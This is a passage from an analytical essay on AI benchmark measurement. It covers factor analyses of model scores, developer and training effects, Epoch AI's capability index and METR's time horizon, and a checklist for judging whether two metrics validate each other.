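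The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is a general factor. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise. These were the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
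|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Pictures of simple physical situations | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

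Burnham read this component as a contrast between agentic tasks and vision, perhaps along with mathematics. A colleague who saw it said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square is that benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic benchmarks account for 54%, the two vision benchmarks for 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 for only 7%. The weakness in mathematics is therefore the least certain part of the description. The five models at the low end all come from OpenAI, so the component could just as well be named after that company.

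The component could also reflect difficulty rather than developer. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o score 1.66 and 1.77, o4-mini and GPT-5 score 2.47 and 2.65, and the Claude models from the list above that have estimates score between 1.81 and 2.26. The weakest and strongest models are therefore at one end of the component and the middling ones at the other, which is the arch that a difficulty factor produces. But a difficulty factor should also order the benchmarks by difficulty, and this component puts FrontierMath Tier 4 on the same side as VideoMME, a much easier test. Burnham's logit transform should also have removed most of the curvature. A developer pattern is still the better explanation, though the arch is a reason to repeat the analysis with newer models.

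Filling in missing scores may have made the pattern stronger. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models, so a missing agentic score for one would be based largely on the scores of the others.

Burnham acknowledges that the component isn't very statistically significant. He gives it some weight because it matches the public impression of Anthropic's priorities, and he takes it as slight evidence that developers have to improve different skills separately.

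### Claude's profile in software and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports part of this description, using domain-specific indices that don't require filling in missing scores. Claude models score higher on the software index than on the general ECI in most generations, including recent ones. They score lower on the mathematics index, but that gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within 1 point of their general ECI.

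Rescaling to the two anchor models can distort these gaps. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mathematics scores implied a level of 126 before rescaling instead of 130, and GPT-5, the other anchor, had no gap. A Claude model with a general ECI of 140 and a true gap of 4 points would show a gap of only 1.7 after rescaling. One with a general ECI of 155 and the same true gap would show 4.2. In this example, rescaling makes the gap look smaller in older models and appear to widen over time, so it can't explain the narrowing that Epoch AI reports.

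However, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are closely related, so they count as little more than one observation. The software result is more convincing because it has held across several generations, but successive Claude models also share much of their training. Their scores show that Anthropic's models have a stable profile, but are weak evidence about whether software and mathematics separate in other companies' models.

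### Contributors and base models on an open leaderboard

Open models allow more detailed tests because researchers often know which base model each one comes from. *AI Cartography* analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared six factor structures by how well they fit the data and how well they predicted held-out answers. The bifactor model had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor. Allowing the bifactor model's benchmark factors to correlate improved the fit slightly but lowered the AUROC to 0.77.

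The benchmark factors are not necessarily skills. Flexible models still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name describes only part of what its questions share beyond the general factor.

The study also divided the variance in scores among possible sources. The contributor, a grouping based mainly on who submitted the model, accounted for about 9%, more than architecture (4%) and type of post-training (2%) combined. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, but standardising each benchmark's scores removes them. The contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance.

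Most of this supports the general factor, because the 9% covers only advantages that a contributor's models have on all benchmarks. Advantages on particular benchmarks, which could produce residual factors, accounted for another 4%. Model size accounted for about 40% of the variance in a separate calculation. That figure can't be added to the contributor percentages, because some contributors submit larger models than others. Contributors also differ from developers, since thousands of people submit models built on Meta's or Alibaba's base models.

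Training recipes can shift benchmark scores in opposite directions. After controlling for model size and contributor, instruction tuning had a coefficient of +1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval, the instruction-following test, and −1.03 on the factor for MuSR, the story-reasoning test, though the MuSR estimate was less stable. This contrast may come from one step in training, but an analyst who ignored training methods might conclude that precision and flexible reasoning are competing abilities.

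*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the base model. Of the 4,576 models in its leaderboard table, 332 were versions of Qwen2.5-14B. In the pooled table, the first three principal components explained 97% of the variance (76%, 15% and 6%).

The researchers then extracted three components separately from the descendants of each of eight base models. The components described almost the same three dimensions for five base models, but clearly different ones for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scores near the guessing rate could partly explain the difference for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is tiny. The researchers also hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B descendants and predicted them more accurately from other descendants of that model than from the whole leaderboard. A factor from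 the pooled table can therefore describe a particular family poorly.

Models built from the same base model share their pretraining, so differences in their scores come from later training. Jin and colleagues looked for capabilities that affect one another in a fixed order. They assumed that each capability affects benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, but that the strength of the links between capabilities can vary between base models. Using four base models, they identified three capabilities and found that general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics.

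Part of this order depends on the choice of base models. In a post about the paper, Jin and colleagues report that adding two smaller base models turned the first capability into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The other two capabilities stayed the same, and an experiment also supports the link between them. Fine-tuning three models on about 500 instruction-following examples improved their scores on hard mathematics problems. The researchers think some gains in mathematics after fine-tuning may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. If so, a common training step can raise IFEval and MATH scores together even though the two benchmarks test different skills.

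### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise scores by preparing models for a type of test without showing them its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Examples include adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes models harder to compare.

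They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy $A$ from pretraining compute $C$:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $r$ is the guessing rate, $c_e$ is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

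The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. The researchers correctly calculated the uncertainty of this lead by model family, but with few families the test could miss a moderate difference.

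Two further experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them a lead over the rest much like that of the newer models, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text, newer models had no apparent unfair advantage. The advantage appeared when the models had to choose among lettered options, as on MMLU. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because both formats used the same questions.

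Developers' training choices can produce both general and residual factors. If some developers prepare their models for many kinds of test, those models will do better on most benchmarks, which strengthens the general factor. If developers prepare for different kinds of test, their choices produce residual factors that look like skills. For example, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag could share a factor because all three require a letter as the answer, although MMLU tests knowledge and HellaSwag tests everyday sentence completion.

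### Fine-tuning every model before the test

In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared these models' scores with those of the originals.

| Measure | Original models | After fine-tuning |
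|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmark rankings (Kendall's measure) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component's share of variance, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Second component's share, Qwen models only | 9% | 2% |

After fine-tuning, agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and benchmarks in different subjects often agreed about as well as benchmarks in the same subject. The score table therefore became nearly one-dimensional. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other components in ordinary scores may reflect how much each model had trained for particular tasks.

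The second component still explained half of the variance that the first left unexplained, so the remainder is not obviously noise. Within the Qwen family, the second component's share was only 2%, which suggests that the second dimension in the full table mostly consists of differences between families that this amount of fine-tuning didn't remove.

However, the remaining dimension may largely reflect scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with pretraining compute. Among models closer in size, other differences could explain more of the variation in scores. Fine-tuning may also have made the scores more reliable by teaching weak models the answer format, which would strengthen the first component even if the models had been equally prepared from the start.

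The choice of benchmarks limits the result too. The researchers dropped six candidates with anomalies, such as fine-tuning failing to improve over 20% of models. Nearly all of the 24 benchmarks were short multiple-choice tests and none was agentic, so the study can't show whether the contrast Burnham found would remain if models were equally prepared.

The method is hard to apply to frontier models because some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning and many benchmarks have no training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that the results can depend heavily on the training data, since fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning datasets can lead to substantially different scores. The paper proposes a reinforcement learning method that needs no training set.

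### Checks for a developer effect

When fine-tuning is impossible, an analyst can still test whether a factor depends on a few families.

The simplest check is to keep one model per family. Ilić and Gignac did nearly this when they removed near-copies from their table. If the choice of model is arbitrary, the analyst should draw one at random from each family, repeat the analysis many times and report the range of results. With ten families, each table has only ten rows, so this check can show that a factor depends on which models were drawn, but it can rarely confirm that a weak factor exists.

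Family effects make use of all the models:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j f_i + \gamma_{c(i)j} + u_{ij}$$

This is the one-factor model from the invariance test, with the same loadings and intercepts for all models, plus a new term, $\gamma_{c(i)j}$, for the usual advantage of model $i$'s family, $c(i)$, on benchmark $j$. If a factor still appears in the remaining part, $u_{ij}$, it separates models within the same family, so a fixed family profile can't be the cause. With 10 families and 40 benchmarks, there are 400 of these advantages, too many to estimate separately from a sparse table. The analyst can assume that they come from a common distribution, as Cai and colleagues did for families' efficiency.

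To find out which developer a factor depends on, the analyst can leave out one developer at a time, fill in the missing scores again and compare the loadings. For Burnham's component, the most informative test would be to leave out Anthropic. If the contrast between agentic and vision benchmarks remained among the other developers' models, the component would describe more than Claude. Leaving out OpenAI would test the other end of the component. Burnham published his data and code, so both tests would take little work.

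Bootstrapping by family shows how much the loadings depend on which families are in the table. With ten families, a given family is missing from 35% of the samples, and a factor that depends entirely on that family would disappear from those samples. Resampling individual models would almost never remove a family of ten models, so the factor would look much more stable.

None of these checks works properly if models are assigned to the wrong families. A model distilled from another company's model belongs partly to both families, and a merge can have several parents. The developer can also be too broad a category because, as Ho and colleagues note, models from the same company may have different strengths. The analyst should repeat the checks with models grouped by base model and by developer.

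### When a company's focus is a skill

A factor that fails these checks can still describe a real ability. If Anthropic trains its models to use tools and recover from errors, and they become better at both, then "Claude models do well here" and "these benchmarks test agentic skill" describe the same fact. Removing family effects would then remove the skill from the data, just as adjusting for compute can remove real general ability. *AI Cartography* makes a similar point about contributors, whose differences are a nuisance when comparing architectures but are the object of study when investigating which training methods work.

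The same applies to training on the test task. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was real for anyone who used them without further training, even though older models could catch up with some fine-tuning. Whether to count such a lead depends on the analyst's goal, which may be to measure what a model can do now or what it could learn to do.

New benchmarks can show how broadly a company's focus improves its models. If Claude models also did better than predicted on agentic tasks outside software that were created after their release, their advantage would be a broad skill. Narrow preparation would better explain an advantage that appeared only on familiar kinds of task.

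Other companies' models provide a stronger test because they separate the skill from the developer. Suppose Google began to concentrate on agentic work, and its models' scores on OSWorld, OSUniverse and The Agent Company rose together by more than their general progress predicted. Burnham's component would then describe a skill that any developer can train, even if it first appeared in Claude models.

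## When a shared factor lets one metric validate another

Two metrics can both load heavily on the general factor and still disagree. Their loadings limit how much they can disagree, but only loosely unless the loadings are very high.

### What two loadings imply

If two metrics have loadings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the general factor, their correlation is

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2 + \rho\sqrt{(1-\lambda_1^2)(1-\lambda_2^2)}$$

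where $\rho$ is the correlation between their residuals. The one-factor model assumes that $\rho$ is zero, but it can be anything from −1 to 1.

| Loading of each metric | Lowest possible correlation | Correlation if residuals are unrelated | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |

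If two metrics each have a loading of 0.70 on the general factor, that factor explains about half of each metric's variance. The metrics can still be uncorrelated if the other halves are strongly negatively correlated. For example, one metric might give higher scores to models that are good at agentic tasks, and the other to models that are good at vision.

The formula can also be used to calculate the residual correlation from the observed correlation and the loadings. Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.92. If both loadings are 0.90, the residuals correlate at 0.58, so the metrics share something beyond general capability. If both loadings are 0.96, the residual correlation is about zero, and the general factor accounts for all of the agreement. In practice, analysts can't estimate loadings accurately enough to tell these cases apart. With 26 models, an estimated loading of 0.93 has a 95%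 interval from about 0.85 to 0.97.

If the general factor explains all of the agreement between METR's time horizon and the ECI, the agreement still supports each metric as a measure of general capability. But it isn't evidence that the time horizon measures the ability to complete long tasks in particular, because a good vocabulary test might have agreed with the ECI just as well.

### The ECI and the time horizon

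Epoch AI designed the ECI to estimate the general factor, so the ECI's loading on that factor should be close to 1. The square root in the formula is then close to 0, and the correlation between the ECI and the time horizon is roughly the time horizon's loading.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random 60% of the models in METR's data. They kept the other 40% for testing and report an $R^2$ of 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. When they used single benchmarks instead of the capability estimate, the median $R^2$ was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had at least five models in common with METR's data.

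The index's lead over the best single benchmarks is less certain. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75 and FrontierMath 0.97, though the latter had only about ten models. Six benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index. The index's own test therefore had around ten models, too few to distinguish a true $R^2$ of 0.5 from one of 0.96.

SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is odd because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a benchmark of software bugs should predict the horizon better than science questions do. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a measure should agree more with measures of the same skill than with measures of other skills, a criterion now called discriminant validity. The time horizon fails this criterion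 on these figures, although the small number of shared models may be the reason.

The fitted line gives the horizon in minutes as

$$\text{horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

where $C$ is capability on the original scale. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the exponent is 9.78 − 4.58, or 5.20, and the predicted horizon is 181 minutes, about 3 hours. For GPT-4, at 1.60, the formula gives 4 minutes.

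The horizon doubles whenever $C$ rises by 0.188. Converted with the index's two anchor models, that is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives as a rule of thumb. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, the formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 months. (Ho and colleagues give about five months in their main text and four in a footnote.)

An $R^2$ of 0.85 can still leave sizable prediction errors. If horizons in the table have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error is 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough to follow progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But among models of similar age, whose horizons might have a standard deviation of only one doubling, predictions with that much error would be worse than guessing the group's average for every model.

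In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours, nearly double the prediction. Uncertainty in the ECI could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Opus 4.5 an ECI interval from 146.6 to 152.6, a 6-point range that corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in the predicted horizon.

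Lewis also points out that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The horizon is expressed in human completion time, but otherwise comparing the ECI with the log horizon is much like comparing it with another benchmark.

### When one metric feeds the other

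The $R^2$ of 0.85 comes from an index that did not include the time horizon, but the horizon is now one of the 59 inputs on Epoch AI's list. The list does not separately include the three task collections that make up METR's suite (HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA), so METR's tasks enter the index only through the horizon.

The horizon is one of the index's 59 inputs, but it can have far more than 1/59 of the weight because most models have scores on far fewer benchmarks. Among models with the same general capability, if residuals on different benchmarks are independent and equally large, an index that averages $k$ benchmarks, including the horizon, correlates with the horizon at $1/\sqrt{k}$. That is 0.50 for models with the minimum of four scores and 0.32 for models with ten. Across all models, the correlation is high even without this overlap and hardly changes with it, so the circularity is easy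 to miss. It matters most when the analyst removes general capability and looks for agreement in what remains.

The index doesn't build in a shared time trend, however. Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores alone, without assuming anything about how capability relates to release date or compute.

### A forecast that one new model reversed

In February 2026, a forecaster on a public forum used the ECI's method to predict the horizons of two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, before METR had measured them. The forecaster added recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, refitted the capability estimates, and regressed the log horizon on capability for eight models that METR had already tested.

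Opus 4.6 had only four usable scores and Codex had three. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The forecaster's followers on social media expected 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The calculation matched their estimate for Codex but put Opus far higher, mainly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster, who suspected that the developers had published flattering scores, guessed 8.7 hours for Opus.

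Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. Opus 4.6 fell slightly below Codex, although neither model's scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a clear lead, with a predicted 11 hours.

METR later estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, higher than both the forecaster's personal guess and the revised calculation, which had put Opus behind Gemini. But METR's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is too wide to show which forecast was best. The reversal is more informative because it shows how unstable an index can be when a model has only three or four scores.

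Whether a model's horizon is longer or shorter than predicted can depend on which benchmarks the index uses. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than the ECI predicted, perhaps because Claude models are strong on agentic tasks. The forecast complicates that explanation, because Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than predicted when the forecaster used an index of ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks.

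### A structural test and a predictive test

*One Capability or Many?* uses two tests to check whether benchmarks meant to represent paid work measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's table are these economic benchmarks: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line), τ²-Bench (using tools while talking to a customer) and τ³-Banking (banking requests with several steps).

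The leaderboard snapshot had 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The study included the 421 with enough scores, and its main tests used the 96 with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data.

The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on it. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 Zhu had required, but the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the near miss matters little. Zhu also admits choosing the threshold after misreading Kearns's results.

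Parallel analysis kept only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or higher on the same one. However, Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded on that factor at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

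The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu compared predictions from a model's average score with predictions from its scores on three factors, re-estimating the factors each time so that the held-out results could not influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores with a variance of 1. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four held-out benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain. The gain was nearly the same with only one row per base model, so near-duplicate rows did not cause it.

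The tests give different results mainly because the structural one is much harder to pass. A skill that explains 10% of the variance in each of four benchmarks adds at most 0.4 to an eigenvalue, but the second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass. The same skill could still improve predictions slightly but consistently.

Passing the predictive test doesn't show that the economic benchmarks are distinctive, because the three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by even more on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three also stayed in the table. The average score is a weak baseline because it weights every benchmark equally, and a method that could adjust the weights might predict better even if models had only one ability. Zhu also tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance, which is implausibly low for a general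 factor and suggests that the analysis estimated it poorly.

The result also depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which build predictions from decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the average did. Their squared errors were higher by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the gain from ridge regression. Zhu puts more trust in the linear methods because they predicted best, which is reasonable. A decision tree splits on one factor at a time, so with 96 rows it can only roughly approximate a weighted sum. But the plan had not specified a method, so the positive result depends on a choice Zhu made later. The study is fair evidence that one number misses something, but weak evidence for a separate economic ability.

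The same two tests would work for the time horizon. An analyst would remove it from the ECI, then predict it from the refitted index and, separately, from several factors. If the factors predicted new models' horizons better, the horizon would contain information that a single index misses. If they did not, and the horizon had no factor of its own, Zhu's protocol would class it as another measure of the general trend. It would then agree with the ECI for the same reason that most benchmarks do.

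### One ability or many investments

The value of agreement between metrics also depends on why the general factor exists. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers improve them together because customers want all of them.

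Early large language models looked like products of the deep world. Developers trained them to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and the models beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggests a deep world, since rankings from different benchmarks agreed more once every model had the same preparation.

AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, supports the contingent view. So does developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one general ability were enough. Burnham also cites the component that looked like Claude, though only as slight evidence, and notes that specialised training might also generalise well to other tasks. CodeLlama is a clearer case, because its extra training on code raised some scores and lowered others, which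 a pure version of the deep world can't explain.

Burnham says that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but respond differently when a developer changes priorities. Suppose a company divides its effort equally between software and mathematics, and its models gain 10 points a year in each. It then moves to an 80–20 split in favour of software. In the contingent world, if gains are proportional to effort, software scores now rise by 16 points a year and mathematics scores by 4, whereas in the deep world both still rise by 10.

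In the deep world, the ECI can therefore support the time horizon well even though most ECI benchmarks are not long software tasks, and both metrics provide some information about untested work. A disagreement would suggest that one of them is faulty. In the contingent world, the metrics agree because developers have invested in both kinds of task. A change in budgets could end the agreement without either metric being wrong, and the agreement provides little information about skills that developers have neglected.

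Burnham proposes creating a benchmark of something unusual to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two worlds, so a high correlation between current metrics should be stronger evidence about tasks that resemble their tests than about other kinds of work.

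### A shared acceleration or a shared distortion

Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. A shared acceleration would be stronger evidence that the two metrics measure the same thing than a shared steady rise, because fewer unrelated causes could produce it.

Lewis argues that both accelerations may come from the way the metrics link easier tests to harder ones. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which appeared around the same time, are especially good at these. If the new benchmarks tilted the ECI towards reasoning just as models improved at it, the index would rise faster even if average progress across all skills had not sped up.

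Lewis looked for signs of this in the ECI's benchmark slopes. Benchmarks from 2024 or later had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's original method applies to extreme values. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

METR's suite similarly joins single actions from SWAA, its shortest tasks, to longer tasks, mostly from HCAST. A long task needs many successful steps, so it magnifies small differences between models. Steady improvement per step could therefore look like an acceleration once models reach the longer tasks. Lewis also found that giving Claude Opus 4.6 credit for every short task it had failed would lower its estimated horizon by about 25%. Better performance should not shorten the horizon, so one logistic curve evidently fits the two kinds of task poorly.

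The best defence of the ECI is that steep slopes don't inflate capability, because its statistical model estimates the slopes and corrects for them. Lewis acknowledges that the slopes are as consistent with an index that works correctly as with one that has tilted. Very old and very hard benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because recent models score near the top or bottom of the scale. Progress on a subset of mathematics benchmarks sped up too. A tilt from other subjects towards mathematics can't explain that, though a tilt towards harder reasoning within mathematics could.

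Fithian's reanalysis gives another reply for the time horizon, because horizons grew faster after the best models had left the range of task lengths where longer tasks are barely harder.

*Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by a statistician who works on the ECI, calls the evidence for an acceleration with reasoning models "pretty conclusive". That is plausible for the reasoning-heavy work that both metrics emphasise. It is less clear whether other abilities sped up, and Lewis's objection still holds there, because two metrics that emphasise the same kind of task can't validate each other on other kinds.

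The sizes of the accelerations don't match well either. If every doubling of the horizon corresponds to a fixed number of ECI points, a 90% acceleration in one metric should appear as a 90% acceleration in the other, but the second figure is 40%. The uncertainty in both estimates may be large enough to explain the gap, but the metrics agree more on the direction and rough date of the change than on its size.

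METR could estimate the trend from HCAST alone to test whether joining it with SWAA caused the acceleration. If the acceleration remained, the join could not have caused it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which should make such a test more precise.

### A checklist for convergent validity

The first four checks run from the easiest to pass to the hardest. The fifth determines how much the others are worth.

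1. **The metrics rank models in the same order.** Nearly any two competent measures will do this for models released over several years, and the ECI and the time horizon do. The check says little about the pace of progress. Zhu reports that removing possibly contaminated benchmarks from a price index for AI left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of 1.6.

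2. **They agree among models released within a few months of each other.** This removes most of the shared time trend. With ten unrelated models, two metrics must correlate above 0.63 to pass the usual 5% test, and the differences between models must be larger than the measurement errors. The $R^2$ of 0.85 comes from models released over several years, so it doesn't settle this.

3. **One metric predicts the other for new models.** The analyst should publish the forecast before the measurement and compare it with a simple extrapolation from release dates. A random split of existing models is easier, because newer models can help to predict older ones. The ECI has passed the easier version, but the forecasts for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest that it predicts individual new models only roughly.

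4. **Their residuals agree.** The ECI is itself an estimate of general capability, so it can't confirm what is special about the time horizon. The analyst needs a second measure of long tasks, such as OSWorld or the Remote Labor Index, and a general factor estimated without either one. Models with longer horizons than expected should then also do better than expected on the second measure. Noise makes this hard to detect. If both residuals have a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.40, and it takes about 25 independent models for a correlation of 0.40 to pass the 5% test.

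5. **Their inputs are independent.** The metrics should have no tasks, scores or estimates of human time in common. The current ECI fails this check. A shared dependence on tasks that a program can check, and that developers can therefore train on, is harder to remove. It could inflate both metrics and leave the first four checks intact. A better partner for either metric would use unfamiliar, open-ended work and have people judge the results.
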